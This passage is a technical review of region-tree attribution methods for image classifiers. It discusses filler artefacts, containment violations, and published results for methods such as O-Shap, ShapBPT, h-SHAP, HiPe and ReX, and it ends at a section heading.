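When half of each image was missing, ResNet-50 assigned many photographs to a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly across the classes. Once a quarter of the image was missing, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones. When ViT-S changed its label, the new one was usually still related to the original, such as "sea slug" instead of "flatworm".

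ResNet-50 changed its labels quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, so missing content alone doesn't explain the difference. Retraining it on images with half of the patches blacked out made it considerably more robust, while similar retraining barely changed ViT-S. Jain and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other fillers and architectures, and with superpixels instead of square patches.

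Attributions can also depend on the filler. The researchers computed LIME explanations with eight filler colours and compared the top regions for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the regions agreed only slightly more than random selections did.

This is a serious problem for region trees, because scoring a small region means hiding nearly everything else. With 64 equal leaves, the masked image for a single leaf is 98% filler, far above the 25% at which ResNet-50's labels became largely unrelated to the photograph. Even a region that covers half the image is scored with 50% filler, and only the root is scored with none.

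Later results fit this pattern. Smoothing, which hides random patches, reduces ResNet-50's accuracy more than the Vision Transformer's. Jin and colleagues suggest that transformers lose less accuracy because their training involves random masking. But both Jin and colleagues and Xue and colleagues set hidden patches to zero instead of leaving out tokens, so the zeros may partly explain their Vision Transformer examples, including the goldfish and the sea turtle.

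Leaving out tokens is also less convenient for trees that follow object outlines. An outline usually cuts through some of the 16×16 patches, so a segment would have to be rounded to whole patches before the transformer could score it this way.

### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

Sometimes the decision about the smaller region is the questionable one. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) defines overinterpretation as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful. The paper searched for sets of pixels that were enough for convolutional networks popular at the time to make a confident prediction with the rest of the image hidden. The size of such a set often indicated whether the network had classified the image correctly.

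Combining several networks or randomly dropping parts of the input made the sufficient pixels only somewhat more meaningful. Dropping input resembles the random masking that made ResNet-50 more robust in Jain and colleagues' later experiments, so some of these confident predictions may also have depended on the filler.

If a meaningless leaf is positive and its parent is negative, the classifier's decision about the parent may be the sensible one. Checking containment consistency doesn't show which of the two decisions is wrong. A tree can also be consistent when every decision in it has a bad basis. The paper's example is a cancer classifier for which the pixels of a ruler in the picture are enough to produce the diagnosis. If the ruler's segment and every larger region that contains it are positive, that path has no violation, although the classifier is responding to the wrong thing.

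### Telling the causes apart

Suppose region A grows by adding region B. The change in the masked score is

v(A ∪ B) − v(A) = v(B) + [v(A ∪ B) − v(A) − v(B)].

The term in brackets is the gap between a parent and its children from the previous section. A score can therefore fall because B by itself counts against the class, because A and B interact, or both.

**Competing evidence.** When the region showing the dog's face grows to include the cat, the gap is zero, so the cat accounts for the whole drop. The resulting violation accurately reflects how the classifier responds to a face with a cat beside it.

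If the threshold applies to softmax probabilities, the violation still reflects a real change in the classifier's decision, but only the raw scores show whether support for "dog" fell or support for another class rose.

An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* contains a real case of two closely competing classes. The photograph shows a cardoon, a close relative of the artichoke. After at most three patches were added to the region, the classifier gave "artichoke" a probability of 50.19% and "cardoon" 49.74%. At a threshold of 50%, the enlarged region is negative for "cardoon", although the classifier has almost no preference between the two classes.

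In the "unicycle" example, each half of the bicycle supports the class on its own, and the score falls only when both are visible. This violation reflects a real interaction in the classifier, because the two wheels together change its decision. Redrawing the tree to avoid the violation would hide that interaction.

**A violation can be an artefact of the filler.** The classifier did respond to the masked image as recorded, but partly because of the colour or outline of the hidden area. The violation is therefore a measurement error when used as evidence about the photograph. The formula can't reveal this error because the same filler affects all its masked scores. Checking for it requires repeating the measurement with other fillers or, for a transformer, with the hidden tokens left out.

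If the reversal disappears with another filler, it is not reliable evidence about the image. If it persists across several colours, a real cause is more likely, though every colour can leave the same artificial outline. Comparing a region with the root narrows the possibilities further, because the root has no filler and any artefact must therefore be in the smaller region's score.

The published examples do not show which of these causes is responsible. The change in label from sea turtle to coral reef could involve competition between the animal and its surroundings, an interaction, the zeroed patches, or some combination. Identifying the cause would require the raw class scores, the score of the added patches alone, and a repeat of the test without the zeroed patches.

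None of these studies counted how often a segment in a region tree loses its class when it merges into its parent, or how many of those reversals come from each cause. Counting the reversals without sorting them by cause would take little compute. A balanced binary tree with 64 leaves has 127 regions, so each image would need 127 runs of the classifier for each filler.

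## Whether the segmentation causes the violations

Zhou and colleagues blame containment violations on how existing methods divide images. They argue that a rectangular grid cuts through objects and that SLIC, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, joins unrelated things. Segmentation can be only part of the cause, because it determines which regions an explanation scores but not how the classifier responds to them.

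A direct test would keep the classifier, filler and scoring rule the same, change only the tree, and count the violations. None of the experiments below includes such a count, but they show what improves when the segmentation changes, and one shows that the improvement can be unrelated to violations.

### O-Shap's results

Zhou and colleagues tested O-Shap with a ResNet50 on ImageNet-S50, a collection of photographs from 50 categories with a mask marking the object's pixels. Three of their scores measure localisation, meaning how well a heatmap matches the position of the object:

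- **Mean intersection over union (mIoU).** Intersection over union divides the number of pixels that two areas share by the number that at least one of them covers. It is 1 when the highlighted area and the object's mask are identical.
- **Energy-based pointing.** This is the share of the heatmap's total value that falls on the object, normally measured inside a box drawn around it.
- **Bounding box.** If the box around the object contains n pixels, this is the share of the n highest-rated pixels that lie inside it.

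Zhou and colleagues describe the last two only in words, so the definitions here are the usual ones. The table compares O-Shap with SHAP and with h-SHAP, an earlier method that uses an axis-aligned tree.

| Score | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 0.2780 | 0.2248 | 0.3375 |
| Energy-based pointing | 0.5659 | 0.4779 | 0.5692 |
| Bounding box | 0.6149 | 0.4937 | 0.4707 |

O-Shap clearly leads in mIoU. Its lead over SHAP in energy-based pointing is only 0.0033, which could easily be chance. Zhou and colleagues don't report the number of test images or the spread of the scores. On the bounding-box score, O-Shap is well behind SHAP and slightly behind h-SHAP, which uses the kind of rectangular tree they consider defective.

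The comparison with h-SHAP doesn't isolate the effect of the tree either, because h-SHAP differs from O-Shap in more than its regions. It handles only yes-or-no scores, which is why Rashid and colleagues left it out of their own tests.

Zhou and colleagues built the variants that would isolate the tree's effect, one with axis-aligned segments and one with SLIC, but they show only heatmaps for these, on six images, and give no scores. O-Shap's heatmaps look more precise. Zhou and colleagues state that both variants fail the positive T-property, but they don't report how often. They also list AOPC, a score for how the classifier's prediction changes when features are altered, as a measure but don't report it in the results.

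Zhou and colleagues also give too little detail to support their criticism of SLIC. SLIC produces a single flat partition, and if the whole image is the only parent, containment can fail only when the whole image is negative. The whole image is normally positive for the class the classifier has chosen, so a flat SLIC partition would satisfy the requirement automatically. Violations become possible once the superpixels are merged into intermediate regions, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain how their SLIC variant does this.

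### The same formula with a different tree

ShapBPT, which Rashid and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, allows a much cleaner comparison. They calculated Owen values with the same recursion and the same number of classifier runs on two trees, an axis-aligned one and a binary partition tree (BPT). Each merge in the BPT joins the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance

dist(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) = clr² · area · √perimeter.

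All three quantities describe the region that the merge would create. The term clr² is the sum, over the colour channels, of the squared difference between the highest and lowest values. The area keeps the tree reasonably balanced, and the perimeter discourages ragged shapes.

This formula doesn't use the classifier, so nothing in it favours containment. If the invented dog had a white face and a brown body and sat beside a white cat, the BPT could easily merge the face with the cat. That would produce the same violation as in the grid tree.

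Rashid and colleagues use four scores. Let S_q be the highest-rated fraction q of the pixels and G the object's true pixels:

- **Insertion score, AUC⁺ = ∫₀¹ v(S_q) dq.** This is the average masked score as pixels appear in order of importance. Higher is better.
- **Deletion score, AUC⁻ = ∫₀¹ v(N∖S_q) dq.** This is the average score as pixels disappear in the same order. Lower is better.
- **AU-IoU.** This averages the intersection over union of S_q and G over all values of q.
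- **max-IoU.** This is the highest intersection over union at any q, so it assumes that someone who knows the answer has chosen the threshold.

AU-IoU cannot reach 1. For an object that covers a fraction g of the image, even a perfect ranking scores g/2 + g·ln(1/g), which is 0.47 for a quarter of the image and 0.28 for a tenth. The score is therefore useful for comparing methods on the same images, but not results across collections.

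The seven experiments covered very different tasks:

| Images | Number | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 | 574 | ResNet50 |
| ImageNet-S50 | 574 | artificial linear classifier |
| ImageNet-S50 | 621 | Swin vision transformer |
| MS-COCO, everyday scenes | 274 | YOLO11s object detector |
| CelebA, faces | 400 | convolutional network |
| MVTec, hazelnuts with and without defects | 280 | anomaly detector |
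| ImageNet-S50 | 593 | ViT-Base vision transformer |

Rashid and colleagues publish the scores as plots and report that the BPT outperformed the axis-aligned tree overall, though on the ResNet50 photographs the axis-aligned tree had a slightly better insertion score and a worse deletion score. Their significance tests assess only whether all the methods in an experiment, up to 14 of them, have the same average, so a significant result doesn't show that the difference between these two trees is significant. Still, a similar result across convolutional networks, transformers and a detector is much stronger evidence for better trees than a few heatmaps would be.

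They also tested which parts of the merging rule matter, using 100 images and 100 classifier runs per image. Removing the perimeter reduced AU-IoU by 2.65% and max-IoU by 3.78%, while removing colour reduced them by 12.61% and 24.40%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the object differing in colour from its background, which is common in photographs but not guaranteed.

### Better heatmaps without fewer violations

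The artificial classifier in the second experiment gives the clearest answer about violations. Its score is the share of the object that is visible,

v(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|.

Uncovering more pixels cannot lower this score, so containment holds in every tree at every threshold. The axis-aligned tree had no violations for the BPT to remove, but the BPT still achieved better scores at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs.

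The difference comes from regions that are still undivided when the budget runs out. A region T adds |T ∩ G| / |G| to the score whatever else is visible, and the recursion spreads this amount evenly over T. If 60% of a rectangle lies on the dog, the dog's pixels in it get 60% of their correct value and the background pixels get the same amount. Regions that follow the dog's outline are less mixed, so the heatmap becomes sharp after fewer splits. If both trees were split down to pixels, their heatmaps for this classifier would be identical.

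Rashid and colleagues repeated the experiment with budgets from 100 to 2,000 runs, in steps of 100. The axis-aligned tree needed a much larger budget to match the BPT. They measured this only for the artificial classifier, which has no interactions and no trouble with filler, so the gap may be larger or smaller for real networks.

Violations can also leave these scores unchanged. In the invented image, the fully split object tree and grid tree both rank the dog's face and body first, then the grass, then the cat, though the face and body tie in the object tree. All four of ShapBPT's scores depend only on the ranking, so both trees get the same scores if the tie is broken to match the grid tree's order. Only the grid tree violates containment at a threshold of 0.5.

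ShapBPT's user study raises a similar problem. Twenty graduate students with a background in machine learning each ranked four heatmaps for four images by how much they helped them understand the prediction. Of the 80 rankings, 51% put the BPT first:

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| BPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM (based on the network's internal activity) | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
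| Axis-aligned tree | 6% | 3.24 |

The difference between the two trees was significant (p = 0.00008), but the BPT's lead over GradCAM and LIME was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.079 and 0.092). The students later said they liked the BPT heatmaps because they were crisp and had little noise. This is an advantage for people who read heatmaps, but the students could not check whether the crisp regions matched what the classifier had used.

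### No tree wins under every setting

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues compared three kinds of tree in xAiTrees, their method for scoring regions by how much hiding them changes the output. One was a BPT that merged regions by the strength of the borders between them instead of by ShapBPT's formula. The other two were watershed trees. A watershed algorithm treats the border map as a landscape in which strong borders are ridges. It starts a region in each valley and then merges the valleys, in an order that depends here on their area or volume.

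Some borders came from an edge detector that marks outlines much as a person would. Others came from a pixel-level explanation of the network, such as Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, so that the regions followed what the network responded to.

The table shows how often VGG-16 changed its label when the researchers hid the highest-scoring regions in 512 photographs of cats and dogs. A higher percentage is better.

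| Source of borders | Smallest region (pixels) | BPT | Watershed by area | Watershed by volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image edges | 200 | 51% | 30% | 33% |
| Image edges | 500 | 45% | 31% | 33% |
| Integrated Gradients | 200 | 33% | 42% | 33% |
| Integrated Gradients | 500 | 12% | 43% | 34% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 200 | 63% | 41% | 31% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 500 | 49% | 41% | 29% |

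The BPT achieves both the best and the worst result. With Integrated Gradients and a minimum of 500 pixels, hiding its chosen regions did not lower the score in 82% of the photographs. The minimum size matters on small images too. On the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10, with borders from image edges, the BPT beat watershed by area (44% to 38%) when the minimum was 4 pixels, but lost (29% to 38%) when it was 16.

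Some of the BPT's success may also come from hiding more of the image. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues measured the average change in output per hidden pixel. For image edges and a minimum of 200 pixels, this was 0.00023 for the BPT and 0.00063 for watershed by area, even though the watershed tree changed fewer labels.

Regions based on the network's attributions are not always easier for people to use than regions based on image edges. The researchers trained three networks on deliberately biased data, such as dogs shown only with metal grids, and asked 34 volunteers what the explanations highlighted. They counted a bias as detected if a volunteer named it or said that the focus was on the background. With watershed trees and the same occlusion score, image edges led to more detections for two of the networks (20.5% against 15.2%, and 57.6% against 40.7%), and Integrated Gradients led to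 more for the third (51.5% against 42.4%). In the label-changing test with the same trees, Integrated Gradients had done better (43% against 31%).

### Segments from a model that recognises objects

The object-outlining network Segment Anything can often identify a brown body and a white face as parts of one dog, which a program can't do from colour and edges alone. *Beyond Pixels* uses this network in DSEG-LIME, a version of LIME, and compares its segments with those of four older algorithms: SLIC, Quickshift, Felzenszwalb and watershed. The comparison used 100 selected ImageNet photographs, with about 21 segments per image for every algorithm. Each explanation consisted of up to three segments.

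For EfficientNetB4, a convolutional network, hiding the explanation changed the label in 72 of 100 images with Segment Anything, compared with 33 to 44 with the older algorithms. One likely reason is that Segment Anything often puts a whole object in a single segment, so hiding that segment removes all the evidence from the object at once.

Containment depends on how the classifier responds to a region alone, and there the choice of segmentation mattered much less. The next table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the classifier kept its label with only the explanation visible:

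| Classifier | Segment Anything | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| ResNet-101 | 48 | 42 | 26 | 37 | 29 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 46 | 43 | 27 | 37 | 35 |
| ViT-384 | 37 | 27 | 24 | 22 | 23 |

The best and worst segmentations differ by 11 to 22 images for a given classifier, while the best and worst classifiers differ by 40 to 56 images for a given segmentation. This suggests that the classifier affects how a partly hidden image is labelled more than the segmentation does. These figures are not counts of violations, however, because a violation is a positive region inside a negative one, and a region that loses the label on its own is not that.

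In an online study with 87 participants and 20 of the images, people preferred the explanations with whole objects. They gave the Segment Anything version an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the runner-up, Felzenszwalb. The Segment Anything version is slower, taking 28.5 seconds per explanation compared with about 16 for SLIC. *Beyond Pixels* also warns that the method may do worse than older algorithms when identifying meaningful parts requires specialist knowledge.

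### Why these segments do not form a region tree

DSEG-LIME can show several levels of detail, but its main tests used only the first, so they compare flat partitions. To obtain further levels, the method makes one segment a child of another if the share of it that lies inside the other exceeds a threshold. It then divides only the most important segments and scores the image again with their children.

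This produces a hierarchy that a person can explore, but it doesn't satisfy the definition of a region tree. With a threshold below 100%, a child may extend beyond its parent. The children also may not cover the whole parent. For example, Segment Anything might outline a car, its doors and its windscreen, but not the rest of the bodywork. DSEG-LIME assigns any uncovered pixels to the nearest segment, which fills the gaps but can move pixels from one object to another.

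Rashid and colleagues considered using Segment Anything in ShapBPT but decided against it because its automatic mode returns a flat list of masks, many of which overlap, with no record of which mask belongs inside which. The Owen recursion needs children that are disjoint and together make up their parent. If the doors and windscreen were the car's only children, their values would generally not add up to the car's value, because no child's value would include the bodywork's contribution.

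The simplest repair is to treat the leftover bodywork as another child. Rashid and colleagues suggest a more thorough repair. They would paint the masks onto the image from largest to smallest, so that each pixel ends up in one segment, and then merge neighbouring segments into a tree. They add that this tree may not be binary, in which case the recursion would have to change. Their appendix already contains a version of the recursion for any number of children, but splitting a region into m children takes 2ᵐ − 2 new classifier runs in each context, which is 62 runs for six children compared with 2 for two.

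### What a better tree can repair

Four segments can form 15 different binary trees, few enough to check all of them for the invented image. At a threshold of 0.5, 11 of the 15 violate containment:

| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dog is a region | 2 trees | 1 tree |
| No region matches the whole dog | 2 trees | 10 trees |

Keeping the dog together helps a great deal here, which supports Zhou and colleagues' general idea, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for consistency. Two of the consistent trees first merge the grass with just the face or just the body. The violating tree in the top row has perfect outlines but adds the cat to the dog before it adds the grass, which gives a region with a score of 0.4. The order of merging can therefore cause a violation even when every segment is correct.

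When the whole image is negative and a leaf is positive, as in the bicycle example, every arrangement of the segments contains a violation. Leaving the bicycle undivided would make the explanation consistent, but it would hide that the classifier mistakes half a bicycle for a unicycle.

Better outlines don't solve the filler problem either, and may introduce a new one. When a segment follows a dog's outline exactly, hiding it leaves a dog-shaped patch that the classifier may still recognise as a dog. *Beyond Pixels* acknowledges that replacing segments with a fixed value can bias such tests, and suggests filling them with content from a generative model.

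## What a violation costs when the search works from coarse to fine

Scoring every region of a deep tree takes too many runs of the classifier, so many methods score the large regions first and subdivide only those that score well. The parts of a region that isn't subdivided never get their own scores. One wrong decision near the root can remove half the image from the explanation, and the heatmap doesn't show that anything is missing.

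The simplest coarse-to-fine search opens a region only if it is positive when shown alone. The search therefore reaches a positive segment only if every region above it is also positive, which containment consistency guarantees. In the grid tree from the invented example, the region with the face and the cat is negative, so the search never opens it and misses the face. This is a better argument for containment than readers' expectations, because a violation here makes the search miss evidence.

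Published methods use other scores and cut-offs, so they don't always lose a segment at the same places where containment fails.

### h-SHAP and its assumption

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, start from the idea that if an area of an image is uninformative, its parts are uninformative too. Their method, h-SHAP, works as follows:

1. Cut the image into four quadrants.
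2. Run the classifier on all 16 combinations of visible and masked quadrants, and calculate each quadrant's exact Shapley value.
3. Discard every quadrant whose value does not exceed a cut-off τ.
4. Treat each remaining quadrant as a new image, with everything outside it masked, and repeat until the pieces reach a minimum size s.

The heatmap gives all pixels in the surviving pieces the same positive value and all other pixels zero, so it cannot show evidence against a class.

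h-SHAP lacks additive consistency even in the cases it was designed for. Each step masks everything outside the current region, so the children's Shapley values add up to the classifier's score when only the parent is visible, not to the parent's own Shapley value. For example, if two quadrants each contain an infected cell, each quadrant has a Shapley value of ½, but the values of the four pieces of either quadrant add up to 1.

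Those cases come from multiple-instance learning, in which a collection is positive if any of its members is. A blood smear, for example, counts as infected if at least one cell is infected. Teneggi and colleagues first state the assumption for the whole image, which is positive if and only if some part of it is. They say the search can then ignore any quadrant with a value of zero.

That conclusion requires the assumption to hold for every masked copy of the image as well. Suppose the classifier in the invented example outputs only "yes" or "no", with a threshold of 0.5. The whole image and the face each get a "yes", so the assumption holds for the complete image. But the region containing the face and the cat gets a "no" by itself, and the body and the grass get a "yes" with or without it. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, and a search with τ = 0 discards it, along with the face.

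The proofs use a stronger assumption, that a set of pixels is positive if and only if it contains at least one important pixel. This amounts to containment consistency and its converse for every region. A quadrant then has a positive Shapley value whenever it contains an important pixel, so the search loses no important pixels at τ = 0.

Under this assumption, if k of the n pixels are important, each has a Shapley value of 1/k and the rest have zero. With s = 1, h-SHAP produces exactly this map. Larger pieces also include some unimportant pixels, but the cosine similarity between the two maps, which is 1 when they are proportional, is still at least

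max(1/√s, √(k/n)).

For pieces of 16 pixels, the first term guarantees only 0.25.

The search needs at most 16·k·log₄ n runs, where k is now the number of surviving pieces. Finding a single important pixel in an image of 1,024×1,024 pixels takes at most 160 runs, while a complete Owen calculation on a balanced binary tree would take about 730 billion. The reduction in runs shrinks as more of the image matters. In a workshop version of the paper, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) show that the expected number of opened regions rises with the share of important pixels and, for a four-way tree, approaches (n − 1)/3, the total number of regions that can be split.

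### Tests and failures of h-SHAP

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-SHAP on three yes-or-no tasks. The networks classified artificial images by whether they contained a cross, blood smears by whether they contained a malaria parasite at a particular stage, and street scenes by whether they showed a green traffic light. The networks were over 99% accurate on the first two tasks and about 95% accurate on the third. The researchers then explained the classifications of 600 artificial images, 112 smears and 300 street scenes that the networks had correctly labeled as positive.

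The F1 score combines the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the target with the share of the target that is highlighted. h-SHAP scored higher on this measure than the other Shapley-based methods on all three tasks and was 10 to 100 times faster. Only Grad-CAM was faster, and it was less accurate.

These tasks suit the assumption unusually well. A healthy cell is not evidence against an infected one, so large regions rarely contain anything that cancels the target the way the cat does in the invented image. But Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that the networks trained on real photographs may not satisfy the assumption, which makes the heatmaps noisier. An F1 score also doesn't show how often the search missed a target completely rather than outlining it badly.

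Teneggi and colleagues report that the search clearly fails when the minimum size is too small. On the blood smears, it still recognised a cell when the pieces were somewhat smaller than the cell, but the map broke down with patches of 5×5 pixels. The network can't recognise a parasite from such a small patch, so a positive parent has no positive children, and the converse requirement fails. They suggest repeating the search with smaller and smaller pieces to find the size at which this happens.

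The search fails in the same way on the bicycle example. Each half scores 0.1 and the whole scores 0.9, so each half has a Shapley value of 0.45 and passes a cut-off of 0.2. But h-SHAP then searches each half with the other half masked, which leaves only 0.1 to divide among the pieces.

A target can also straddle the border between quadrants. Teneggi and colleagues call this a minor limitation and propose shifting the grid several times and averaging the maps. They also suggest trees that follow the image's content, but leave these to future work.

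h-SHAP can also set τ to a percentile of the values at each level instead of a fixed number, and the experiments used the 70th percentile. With four quadrants, this keeps at most two at the first split unless some values are equal. Under the multiple-instance assumption, all quadrants that contain a target have equal values, so the search keeps them all. But a real network's scores are rarely exactly equal, so if three quadrants contain targets, the search may discard one.

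### Losing the strongest segment

h-SHAP would find both parts of the dog in the invented image if each of the four segments filled one quadrant. It would calculate the ordinary Shapley values, 0.5 for the face and 0.5 for the body, and both pass a cut-off of 0.2. The trouble starts when the face and the cat share a quadrant. The grid tree shows this in miniature, with two halves instead of four quadrants.

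The table applies a cut-off of 0.2 to the grid tree's Owen values.

| Region | Value | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| face and cat | 0.15 | discards it |
| body and grass | 0.55 | opens it |
| dog's body | 0.475 | keeps it |
| grass | 0.075 | discards it |
| dog's face | 0.55 | never scores it |
| cat | −0.4 | never scores it |

The explanation contains only the dog's body. The search misses the face, the segment with the highest value, because the face shares a parent region with the cat, which cancels most of the face's value in the parent's total.

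Additive consistency holds at every step, as it does in any tree, but the sums can still mislead. A careful user might subtract the body's 0.475 from the total of 0.7 and conclude that the explanation leaves out only 0.225. That remainder includes the strongest evidence for the dog and all the evidence against it.

Replacing the Owen values with h-SHAP's own calculation makes no difference at the first split, because both methods give the halves 0.15 and 0.55. The search therefore loses the face whether or not the values further down add up to those of their parent regions.

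Containment prevents this loss only when the search decides by masked scores rather than attributions. If the cat lowers the score by c, the region with the face and the cat has a masked score of 0.8 − c and an Owen value of 0.55 − c, while the face's own Owen value stays at 0.55. With c = 0.3, the region's masked score is still positive at 0.5, but its Owen value of 0.25 would fail a cut-off of 0.3.

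### Postponing a region instead of discarding it

SHAP's Partition Explainer never discards a region for scoring badly. Its source code keeps unsplit regions in a queue and repeatedly splits the one at the front until it has used up its budget, which is 500 runs by default. Each split takes two runs. At the end, the program spreads the value of each unsplit region evenly over that region's pixels.

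Each region has a separate entry in the queue for each context. After the first split of the grid tree, the region with the face and the cat is in the queue twice, once with the other half masked (where it adds 0.4) and once with the other half visible (where it subtracts 0.1). The program ranks the entries by the absolute size of the change multiplied by the weight of the context. The table shows the calculation one split at a time, assuming that all segments have the same area. The count excludes the two runs for the complete image and the fully masked one.

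| Runs | Latest split | Face | Body | Grass | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | whole image | 0.075 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.075 |
| 4 | body and grass, rest masked | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 6 | face and cat, rest masked | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.075 | −0.225 |
| 8 | body and grass, rest visible | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.075 | −0.225 |
| 10 | face and cat, rest visible | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.075 | −0.4 |

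Every row sums to 0.7, including the rows that show the cat as evidence for "dog". After 6 runs, the cat has the correct sign and the face scores well above the grass. A search with a cut-off of 0.2 would also use 6 runs on this tree (2 for the first split and 4 to open the body and the grass in both contexts), but it would have no score for the face.

Postponing a region is safer because more runs can correct the result. According to SHAP's notebook on its *Partition explainer*, the method often leaves credit on regions it has not split, and with an unlimited budget it gives the same answer as an exact calculation. But real budgets are small compared with real trees. If the program split every region equally, 500 runs would complete only four levels, or 16 regions. It can reach smaller details only by leaving other parts of the image undivided, and those parts are likely to include any region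 whose contents cancel.

The ranking rule therefore matters, and Rashid and colleagues describe two for ShapBPT. In the main text, the method splits the region with the largest sum of pixel values. In the appendix, it orders the queue by a weight that starts at 1 and halves with every split. Taken literally, the second rule makes the method go through the tree level by level regardless of the scores, although Rashid and colleagues call the algorithm equivalent to SHAP's.

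Ranking by the sum is more vulnerable to cancellation than SHAP's rule. If the cat lowers the score by 0.55, the region with the face and the cat adds 0.25 in one context and subtracts 0.25 in the other. Its sum is zero, so it would rank below any region with a positive sum. SHAP's rule gives each of the two entries a priority of 0.125. Neither rule can detect a face and a cat that cancel within the same context, because the classifier's output then doesn't change.

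### Searching by deletion

*Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) introduced hierarchical perturbation, or HiPe, which deletes regions instead of showing them alone. HiPe lays overlapping squares over the image and replaces the pixels of one square at a time with their average. It adds any drop in the class score to the heatmap and ignores any increase. It keeps a square for the next round only if some point inside it reaches the midpoint between the lowest and highest values on the map so far. It then halves the size of the squares and repeats. For an image of 224×224 pixels, the first round uses 49 squares, each 56 pixels wide.

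HiPe discards a region if deleting it hardly lowers the score, assuming that deleting only part of it wouldn't lower the score much either. The grid tree violates this assumption. Deleting the face and the cat together raises the score from 0.7 to 0.8, which HiPe counts as a drop of zero. Deleting the body and the grass together lowers it by 0.3, so HiPe keeps only this half, whose drop is above the midpoint of 0.15. In the next round, deleting either the body or the grass alone lowers the score by 0.3. The finished map assigns equal importance to the grass and the dog's body, and no importance to the face.

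The overlap between squares makes this less likely in practice, since the face would probably also lie in a square without the cat. The moving cut-off makes it more likely. Cooper and colleagues chose the midpoint because a single strong region raises it sharply, which saves many runs. But if the drops in score range from zero to 1.0, the midpoint is 0.5, and the search discards a region that lowers the score by 0.4.

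They also acknowledge that HiPe can't detect when deleting two separate objects together has a larger effect than deleting either one alone. Their example is a microwave and an oven. If either is enough for the classifier to recognise a kitchen, deleting one at a time has little effect, and the search may discard both.

HiPe is much faster than comparable methods. Cooper and colleagues compared them using the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a heatmap lies on the object. On a large collection of everyday photographs, HiPe succeeded in 54.6% of cases and took 0.94 seconds per image. RISE, which averages over thousands of random masks, succeeded in 55.6% and took 26 seconds. Extremal Perturbation, which optimises a mask for each image, succeeded in 55.7% and took 53 seconds. Because the pointing game checks only one point, a map can lose every other relevant region without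 lowering its score.

### Searching for a sufficient region

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) define an explanation as a smallest set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give the original label when the rest of the image is masked. Finding such a set exactly is intractable, as *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) points out, so their tool, ReX, approximates it with a coarse-to-fine search.

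ReX divides the image into four parts, tests combinations of them, and assigns each part a degree of responsibility for the label. According to *You Only Explain Once* (2023), the degree is 1 if the part is sufficient alone and 1/5 if the smallest sufficient combination has five parts. ReX then refines the parts with high responsibility, ranks the pixels, and adds them in that order until the classifier gives the original label.

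A coarse-to-fine search assumes that a part with low responsibility contains nothing a small explanation needs. Suppose ReX started with the two halves of the grid tree and counted a score of at least 0.5 as "dog". The half with the body and the grass is sufficient alone, so its responsibility is 1. The half with the face and the cat has a responsibility of 0, because it is not sufficient alone and is not needed when the other half is present.

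ReX would lose the face, but its answer would still be correct by its own definition, because the body alone is sufficient for the label. The loss doesn't matter to a user who wants one reason for the label, but it does matter to a user who wants to check whether the classifier recognises dogs by their faces. Chockler and colleagues report that ReX's explanations cover 3–5% of the image on average, less than those of any other black-box tool they tested. Small size is a sensible goal for sufficient sets, but it favours explanations that leave out redundant evidence.

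ReX has a safeguard that h-SHAP and HiPe lack. It repeats the search many times from different random partitions, as *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes. Four segments can form two pairs in three ways, and the face is paired with the cat in only one of them. In the other two, the face's pair is sufficient for "dog", so the search splits it further. If ReX averaged over all three, the face and the body would each have a responsibility of 2/3, and the grass and the cat would have zero.

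### The cost of a safer search

Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 lets the search open both halves of the grid tree and find the face, using 10 runs instead of 6. But no cut-off is low enough for every image. If the cat lowers the score by 0.55 or more, the region containing both the cat and the face has a value of zero or less, and even τ = 0 discards the face.

Lower cut-offs also require many more model runs in deeper trees. A search with h-SHAP's four-way split and five levels takes 80 runs if it keeps one quadrant at each split, 496 if it keeps two, and 5,456 if it keeps all four.

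Another remedy is to keep positive and negative parts apart, so that the region with the face and the cat has two values, +0.55 and −0.4, instead of their sum. The search would open the region because of the 0.55. But the two values are available only after splitting the region, which takes the extra runs that the cut-off was meant to avoid. A compromise is to split every quadrant once before deciding whether to discard it. With one survivor per level, the five-level search would then take 272 runs instead of 80. The search would still miss a face and a cat that separate only two levels further down.

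If its rule keeps negative relevance, relevance propagation can give separate positive and negative totals for any region without running the classifier again. These totals don't predict how the classifier responds to a masked image, so they are better suited to choosing which regions to subdivide first than to discarding any.

A better tree can solve the problem without extra model runs. In the object tree, the same cut-off of 0.2 leads the search straight to the face and the body. But a binary partition tree protects the face only if colour and shape separate it from the cat, which nobody can check before the search.

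Using several trees avoids relying on a single one, but the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of trees. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* gives ReX's complexity as order 2ˢ·n·N, where s is the number of parts in each split, n the number of pixels and N the number of initial partitions. Repeating h-SHAP on shifted grids also multiplies the number of runs. Ten shifted grids would raise the limit for one important pixel in a 1,024×1,024 image from 160 runs to 1,600, still far fewer than scoring the whole tree would take.

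## How consistency is tested and what published scores leave out

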